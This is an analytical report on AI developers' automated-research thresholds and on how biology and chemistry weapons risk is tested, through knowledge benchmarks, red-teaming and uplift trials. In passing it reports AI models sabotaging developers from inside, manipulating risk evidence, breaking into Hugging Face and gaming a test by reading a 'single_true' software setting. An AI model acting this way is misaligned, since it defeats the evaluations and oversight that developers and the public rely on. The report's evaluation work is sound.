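For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer past this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about level 4. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, so even the chief executive should be unable to get around the rules on internal use. The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis by then, so Anthropic says the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

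Anthropic's own plan does not promise level 4 security. The company says it will fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. It will also publish risk reports, which at least one outside expert will review. These reports will cover models it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it has not released them. Without that coverage, a company could run an automated research programme for months without publishing anything about its risks.

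When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. It may pause in other cases but does not promise to. Anthropic could therefore continue development without breaking its commitment if a competitor with poor safety measures had a similar model or was close to having one.

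### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, but none for AI research as such. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought these abilities called for its next level of safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, partly because such models might give early warning that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

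In March 2025 Anthropic split its automated-research threshold in two. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth from more compute and better algorithms. Two months later Anthropic said that the danger at the lower level generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. Google, by contrast, bases its security recommendations on what a thief could do with an automated researcher.

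By April 2026, after the February rewrite, the entry-level threshold no longer existed. A model could then do all of a new recruit's work without crossing the automated-research threshold, because substitution means replacing the whole research staff. A separate threshold covers part of this gap. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this separate threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

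The acceleration condition changed again in July. In April, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, so the condition could be met even if models kept improving at the same pace as before. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year, and chip shortages would now cut it to threefold without AI, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI and passes the April test for a doubled rate.

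Anthropic excluded such cases in July, reasoning that if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to stay steady. The current text therefore also requires progress to be double the fastest past rate, which in the example means a yearly gain of at least 81. Anthropic also tightened the last part of the condition. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but since July this has had to seem likely.

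The ruling makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, as Anthropic says it is. But it also means that whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the supply of chips. In the example, AI is already contributing half of all progress. If the shortage ended and AI still doubled the rate, progress could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, even if the model's abilities had not changed. A company that had counted the model as below the threshold would then have little time to prepare.

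Both July changes made the threshold harder to cross, five months after Anthropic had said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder. Anthropic's stated reasons are good enough to explain the changes, though the timing could raise the suspicion that it changed the threshold because its models were approaching it. Anthropic also says openly that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

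### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

OpenAI's lagging indicator for the Critical level is met only after the event it is meant to guard against has happened. If "several months" means three months, or 13 weeks, OpenAI would make 65 weeks' worth of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At four weeks per generation, it would complete three generations of models and start a fourth before it had to halt. Any of those models might have new biology or hacking abilities that OpenAI's oversight had failed to catch.

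OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, and it does not have to seek outside opinions. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Achieving that goal might require OpenAI to stop development under the 2025 rules, so its leadership has a strong reason to hesitate before declaring that the threshold has been reached.

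An honest mistake could have the same effect as a biased decision. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The terms are also hard to measure. OpenAI names no test for a "superhuman" research scientist, and a model might be superhuman at running experiments but poor at choosing them. A "generation" has no fixed size, so a company that releases small updates every month could argue that none of them is a full generation. OpenAI's one example, the step from o1 to o3, does not show how to compare two later models.

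A better threshold would take effect earlier and leave less to the company's discretion. It might apply when progress on a published measure reaches 1.5 times its 2024 rate, or when the company expects it to within six months, though both numbers are just examples. Outside reviewers would check the calculation. Anthropic's threshold already has some of these features, since it requires a doubling instead of a fivefold increase and can apply based on a forecast. But Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

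In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the shared rules described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each successive threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold, but it has not said where the thresholds should be.

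Perplexity is attractive because companies can calculate it without first deciding how much of their research AI did, and outsiders can compare the results if the companies use the same text. But perplexity doesn't show why a model improved, so a company that bought more chips might reach the same threshold as one that had automated its research. This may be acceptable for safety purposes, since a sudden jump in ability is hard to manage whatever caused it. A perplexity threshold would also miss a model that became much better at research without becoming much better at predicting text.

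### The case for earlier and easier measures

The best defence of OpenAI's current wording is that the lagging indicator is only a backstop to the leading one, which can apply before progress speeds up at all. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards for any model that appears likely to cross a threshold. The High threshold is supposed to give further warning. OpenAI says that by that point it must have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical will require.

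Self-certification can also work, as when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity against its commercial interest. But hacking is easier to judge than research acceleration, because testers can give a model a well-protected system and see whether it breaks in. There is no similar test for whether AI sped up a company's progress.

Anthropic's experience suggests that defining a threshold with a number resolves little by itself. In April, its threshold had a clear figure but still produced what Anthropic considered the wrong result in a foreseeable case. OpenAI's lagging indicator also has a figure. Both companies lack an agreed way to measure progress and separate out AI's contribution.

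This is a good reason to add thresholds based on measures that are easier to observe, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help or the computing power that a company's research agents use. These measures should start rising well before overall progress doubles. In the earlier example, AI was doing 60% of the work when progress was only 1.2 times the normal rate. A company that waited for the rate to double would have ignored a long period in which its research increasingly depended on AI.

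An early measure can raise false alarms. If the hypothetical company had to halt development when AI did 60% of the work, it would stop over a small increase in the rate of progress, and would then be tempted to redefine "task" or move the threshold. An early measure is therefore better suited to triggering controls that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as monitoring the company's research agents, limiting their access and telling an outside reviewer how much work they do. The company would spend some money and computing power on a false alarm, but the logs and monitoring would already be in place if progress did accelerate.

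Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its July policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards, but the policy does not include any.

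## Written tests and expert probing of weapons-relevant knowledge

A company can watch its own researchers but not would-be attackers, so its evidence about weapons assistance has to be indirect. Developers usually start with written tests because they can put the same questions to every new model and compare the scores. They also ask experts to question the model more freely.

### How a knowledge test works

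TroubleshootingBench is one of the tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold. To build it, OpenAI asked scientists with relevant PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several of its steps. The scientists then wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures. Each question describes a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong. Independent experts reviewed all 156 questions.

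None of these procedures is online. If they were, a model might have seen them in training and could score well from memory. Withholding the questions prevents this, but it also stops outsiders from checking their quality.

Twelve PhD scientists took TroubleshootingBench to provide a human baseline, and OpenAI set the pass mark at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. With only twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so a different group could easily have produced a different pass mark.

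OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold". The actual capability threshold concerns what novices could do with the model, which an exam score does not measure directly. The argument linking the two is that if practical know-how is a main bottleneck for novices, as OpenAI believes, an expert adviser could supply some of it, and so might a model that answers better than most experts.

### From textbook questions to the Virology Capabilities Test

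Earlier tests were easier. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored about 82% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing, which left little room to measure improvement in the stronger models that followed.

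LAB-Bench, published the same year by the research organisation FutureHouse, came closer to laboratory work. Its ProtocolQA questions describe a published procedure that contains an error and ask how to fix it. OpenAI took 108 of these questions and removed the answer options, so that a model has to write its own answer and cannot find it by elimination. Nineteen PhD scientists took this version, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 54%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 41%. A test from 2024 can evidently still be hard if the model has to write the answer.

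The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out in April 2025. Its main developer is SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The original test had 322 questions written by virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

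On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, even though their questions were matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in the original paper. The newest scores are about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to pass with shortcuts.

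All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap between models and experts. Suppose a question has six statements, and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors are independent, they will get all six right about 23% of the time (0.78^6). Someone who is right 92% of the time will get all six right about 61% of the time (0.92^6). The virologists' low scores therefore don't mean that they know only a fifth of their subject. The newest model may be making about a third as many errors per statement as the average expert (8% instead of 22%), which is still a large difference.

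### What the developers test now

The table shows the main automated tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June. For OpenAI's first four tests, the figure in brackets counts every refusal as a correct answer. The prediction tasks use different scales, so each score can be compared only with its own pass mark.

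| Model | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | VCT | 31% | 56% (63%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41% (45%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63% (90%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | TroubleshootingBench, written answers | 36.4% | 48% (63%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Predicting how well altered viral shells package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
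| GPT-6 Astra | Predicting protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Predicting virus–host interactions | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Predicting viral evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |
| Mythos 5 | VCT | 22.1% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | Two long-form virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Mythos 5 | Getting designs past DNA suppliers' screening | 10 of 10 targets | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos 5 | Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it |
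| Mythos 5 | Predicting how well altered viral shells package | Score of a free protein model | Above it |

OpenAI uses its first four tests for the High threshold and the four prediction tasks for the Critical threshold. Anthropic covers known weapons with VCT, the long-form tasks and the screening test, and novel weapons with the last two tests.

Refusals make some of these scores hard to interpret. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. The pass mark is 48, so Astra passes only if it could have correctly answered at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions might be harder than average. OpenAI treats the higher score as a conservative upper bound.

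Long-form tasks have a different weakness, which is that a model can lose marks by being brief, because graders use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology task, below the 0.81 and 0.82 of two earlier models. Anthropic found that its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earn marks, and did not regard the drop as a real loss of ability. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, a score that rises because a model writes longer answers should not count as a real gain in ability.

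In the computational tasks, a model works as an agent that can write and run code over many steps instead of giving a single answer. For the RNA test, Mythos 5 received measurements of some sequences and had to predict the results for others, then design new ones that would score higher. It had two hours of tool use, roughly as long as the 57 human participants had. The participants came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On prediction, the model scored above the 90th percentile of participants. The data are unpublished, so it could not have memorised the answers.

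Agent tests can fail for reasons unrelated to biology. OpenAI has retired a test that asked a model to pick out working proteins from groups of five without saying how many worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI also retired a DNA design test because another AI model did the grading, so a high score might have meant only that the model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

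OpenAI is still adding tests. One is Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict the results of unpublished biology experiments, according to an OpenAI description quoted by Turner. So far it uses only 21 results, from seven academics, and OpenAI calls it exploratory.

According to its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google similarly tested the model with multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, WMDP and LAB-Bench, and with open-ended questions whose answers specialists judged.

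Newer models no longer improve uniformly on these tests. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that scores on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold had fallen slightly, while scores on those for the Critical threshold had risen slightly.

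### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive, usually without a pass mark. They can follow up a weak answer or change direction, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its own expert panels and one from the consultancy Deloitte. Most of them worked with a version that had its safety training removed. The chemists rated its help at or near specialist level. Two of the biologists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, and reviewers praised its command of the literature. But it invented citations and data, made arithmetic errors and proposed complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued without fixing it.

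The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might replace scarce experts came from a benign exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three experts in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease expert on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours.

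Anthropic thinks this suggests that access to the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the ranking were random (3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5). Every team also had the model, so the exercise cannot show that specialists would have won without it. The 72.5 days is a guess by the graders, who had no group working without AI to compare with.

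OpenAI ran a narrower test with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Turner, it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version that does not refuse. The experts gave it short, open-ended prompts, like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might use to look for ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. The test provides some evidence about unskilled users but less about experts, since Anthropic found that people needed considerable scientific and AI expertise to get the best scientific work out of a model.

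Both companies' results show the same important weakness. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5 was good at extending published knowledge but rarely produced anything genuinely new. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a related limit in an earlier OpenAI model. That model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but biologists who worked with it directly still had to supply judgement and perspective.

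Red-teaming reveals more than a written test, but readers must take much of it on trust. Anthropic's experts graded the feasibility of scenarios they had helped the model write, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory. OpenAI withheld its experts' detailed findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the experts' conclusions.

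### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

If a model cannot explain why a routine experiment failed, a novice who relies on it will probably get stuck. A low score is therefore useful evidence that the model is below the capability threshold, as long as the testers drew out its full ability.

A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. A novice still has to obtain materials, notice that something has gone wrong, describe the problem accurately, carry out the fix by hand and keep going through repeated failures. A written question tests little of this, because whoever wrote it has already identified the problem and chosen the relevant details.

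Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models that could enable novices would pass a test, as would 20% of models that could not. A harmless model would then be 16 times as likely as a dangerous one to fail (80% versus 5%), and a dangerous model would be about five times as likely as a harmless one to pass (95% versus 20%).

Suppose models in general get better at written biology, until 90% of the harmless ones pass too. A harmless model is then almost as likely to pass as a dangerous one (90% versus 95%), so the company learns almost nothing from a pass. The test has saturated, meaning that nearly every new model passes, even though the questions may be as good as ever. The company no longer gets the low scores that used to reassure it.

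A test can saturate in this sense long before any model scores 100%. On VCT, the pass marks are 22% and 31%, and o3 was above both in 2025, although a score of 61% still leaves plenty of room to tell a stronger model from a weaker one. OpenAI suspects that its tacit-knowledge test is saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, and it is considering retiring both.

A company that retires a saturated test still needs evidence about whether its model is dangerous. It can write harder questions, but a model that fails very hard questions may still know enough to help a novice. Without harder questions, the company has to assume that the model is dangerous or run a different kind of study, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI.

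For novel weapons, low scores can still be reassuring. GPT-6 Astra scored below the pass mark on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical threshold. OpenAI's argument is clearest for the protein-function test, in which the model is given results for about half of the protein variants and predicts the rest. Open-ended design is harder, so a model that does badly on this test probably cannot do that either. The pass marks are the weak point, because OpenAI says they were difficult to set for three of the four tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

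### Criticism of the tests

In 2024 OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Luca Righetti argued in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) that the published results did not establish this. The model had done at least as well as experts on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI had given no expert score for the tacit-knowledge questions, so readers could not tell whether the model had matched experts on those questions too.

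Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised the opposite problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). It was concerned that high scores on these tests are weak evidence about the risk of real attacks, which also require physical skills and resources that a written test doesn't measure.

Both criticisms can be right, since a test can be too weak to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. OpenAI has answered part of Righetti's complaint. It now publishes an expert baseline for each of its four High tests, and it treats GPT-6 Astra as High even though the model scores below the pass mark on one of them.

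The developers largely accept Epoch's point. Anthropic says AI's real-world usefulness tends to lag behind its performance on well-defined tasks, so it gives less weight to impressive scores. OpenAI describes its High rating as precautionary and says further laboratory studies may change it. They argue that acting on imperfect evidence is safer than waiting for proof that novices can make a weapon.

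That is a good reason to apply safeguards, but it doesn't make the tests more informative. A company that treats every strong model as High out of caution still needs to know whether the next one is slightly or much more dangerous, because that affects how strong its safeguards should be. Precaution also has a downside, since safeguards can block biologists doing useful work.

Developers can make the questions more realistic by using raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks of this kind. OpenAI notes that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, such as failed experiments and conflicting observations. The new tasks are closer to laboratory work, but the model is still interpreting data from experiments that someone else has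 done.

### Comparing results across developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 both scored about 56%, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the companies handled refusals differently. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed. OpenAI reported 56% with refusals counted as wrong and 63% with them counted as right. Leaving out refused questions would give about 60% (55.8 / 92.7). SecureBio left them out when it tested a pre-release version of Astra, and got 57.8%.

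Reports also use different sets of VCT questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for only the 107 questions that do not need an image, out of a full set that now has 279 questions, down from 322. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, close to the original 22.1%, but a model that is bad at reading images would score better on the text-only version.

Pass marks can differ even when the test is the same. On VCT, Anthropic uses the average expert's score and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile, so a model that scored 25% would pass at Anthropic and fail at OpenAI. The gap is wider on the viral-packaging task, which both companies got from the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's pass mark is the score of a freely available protein model. OpenAI's is 0.600, more than twice the 0.288 that the same protein model scores on OpenAI's version. Mythos 5 passed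 and Astra did not, but this does not show that Mythos 5 is better at the task, because the two versions also use different data and scoring, and only OpenAI's gives the model labelled examples to learn from.

Readers can allow for such differences only if developers report them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a proposed standard for what developers should disclose about these tests. A common standard would let readers see which questions a company used, how it counted refusals and where its human baseline came from. Developers can provide this information without publishing the questions.

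An outside evaluator can remove many of the differences by running the same tests on every company's models, but it has to keep the tasks fixed. SecureBio already does some of this testing. In one of its tests, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. SecureBio's summer report found that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In September, GPT-6 Astra recovered 83% on a set of six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six. Comparing the 83% with the summer report's 82% would therefore hide most of the improvement.

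## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people

Written tests mostly measure what a model can do on its own. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. So far, AI has helped people a lot with written biology problems and plans, but in the largest public trial in a real laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main task than novices without it.

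### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. If volunteers could choose, the more technically confident ones might pick AI, and their confidence could explain any difference in results. Random assignment should make the groups similar apart from the AI, so a difference too large to be chance is probably uplift.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that is difficult in similar ways, such as producing a virus that does not cause disease. The task has to be similar enough to making a weapon for the results to apply, but not so similar that the trial teaches people something dangerous.

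The people who judge the work should not know who had AI, because their expectations could affect the scores. In a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone tested them (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The volunteers still know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try.

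Researchers also choose a primary outcome before they see any results, so that they don't report whichever outcome happens to look significant. If they measured 20 independent outcomes and AI affected none of them, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one looked statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Uplift trials match the weapons thresholds more closely than any other test. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's known-weapons threshold both concern how much a model helps people with basic training, and a trial measures help to people directly. A trial also measures that help against an explicit baseline. Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline because it is the easiest alternative to get. A control group without chatbots is also a rough substitute for OpenAI's and Google's baselines.

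### Trials of written plans

The earliest well-known trials asked people to write plans and found no clear benefit from AI. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three plan a hypothetical biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant.

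OpenAI published a larger trial the same year, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about the steps of creating a biological threat, with biologists gaining 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and students 0.25. OpenAI adjusted its significance tests for the number of outcomes it measured and concluded that the gains were not significant. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the adjustment was too strict because the outcomes overlapped. His objection matters most for the biologists, whose gain was larger.

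Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a much larger effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that the internet-only group averaged 25% of the available marks and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much.

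Anthropic had treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk. But with a control group average of 25%, a fivefold improvement would have required an impossible score of 125%. A ratio also doesn't measure how good the plans are. After a similar trial earlier that year, Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial that counted such mistakes. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a known virus. The grading rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six participants had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed.

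The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and the best one had two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

Even an average of 1.8 failures would leave most protocols unworkable. It corresponds to a 10% chance of failing at each of the 18 points, and if those chances are independent, a protocol passes all 18 only about 15% of the time (0.9^18). At an average of 4.3 failures, the chance is under 1%. People who write one bad step probably write others, so failures are likely to cluster in the same protocols and a few protocols could do better than this suggests, but no participant produced a complete protocol.

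The groups were small enough for odd results to appear. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may have nothing to do with the models.

In June 2026, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. They worked alone on plans involving a novel chemical agent, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, though the plans still relied on unvalidated physics and faced problems of scale that the model could not solve. If all seven chemists with AI outscored all three without it, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 120. A trial this small can therefore detect a very large effect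 but can estimate its size only roughly.

Anthropic calls some of its other exercises uplift trials, although they lack a comparison group. Ten biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview, and five teams of three did so with Mythos 5. Every Mythos 5 plan had critical gaps, and graders did not judge any Mythos Preview plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. These results are useful evidence about the plans, but they can't show how much the models contributed, because nobody wrote a plan without one.

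The same applies to the crop-disease exercise, which Anthropic repeated with Mythos 5.1 in September. In June, two of the three teams of general microbiologists beat all the teams with specialists. In September, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, although the best generalist team still beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

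### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, models could outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but it was unclear whether a novice could use them to do the laboratory work itself. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the people who set out to test this with Active Site. Epoch AI had argued that answering sceptics would probably require trials of physical work. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

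Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It assigned 77 to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

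The participants had five tasks, starting with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment by themselves. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

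Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

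AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

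Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. They also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome. The most likely reading is still that AI helped modestly and that the trial was too small to show whether this help would get more people to the end.

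The participants' opinions were consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned for 75 people per group because they expected 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than these predictions implied, and a trial must be much larger to detect a difference when few people succeed.

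Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. A company would certainly want to know, since the number of successful novices would double. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

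The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. The whole trial would need about 860, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% would take almost 1,500 people per group, and detecting the earlier hypothetical rise from one success in 10,000 to four would take about 44,000 per group.

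After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A company that reads the result as "no uplift" is therefore claiming more than the trial can support. The result is better evidence against a fivefold effect, which lies well outside the confidence interval.

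Researchers can increase statistical power more cheaply than by recruiting hundreds more people. They can measure partial progress, as Active Site did, or give participants more time so that more of them finish. They can also choose easier tasks, but an easier task may leave out the step that would stop an attacker.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when 57 novices worked on biology problems that needed only a computer. The problems came from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores.

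The study was not fully randomised. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The study could therefore compare each of them with themselves, but much of the result depends on these ten people. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on one long task.

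The comparison with experts is also uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had ample time. A fourfold improvement can still leave most answers wrong. For example, if novices without AI got 5% right, those with AI would get about 21%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help. Some novices must have rejected correct answers or asked for help badly. On written questions, at least, an attacker who copied the model's answer might do better than the average participant.

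### Why the results differ

The trials differ in almost every respect, so their results can't be lined up to show a trend. The table shows the main differences.

| Trial | Participants | Models and safeguards | Work judged | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Two chatbots, safeguards on | Attack plans | No significant difference |
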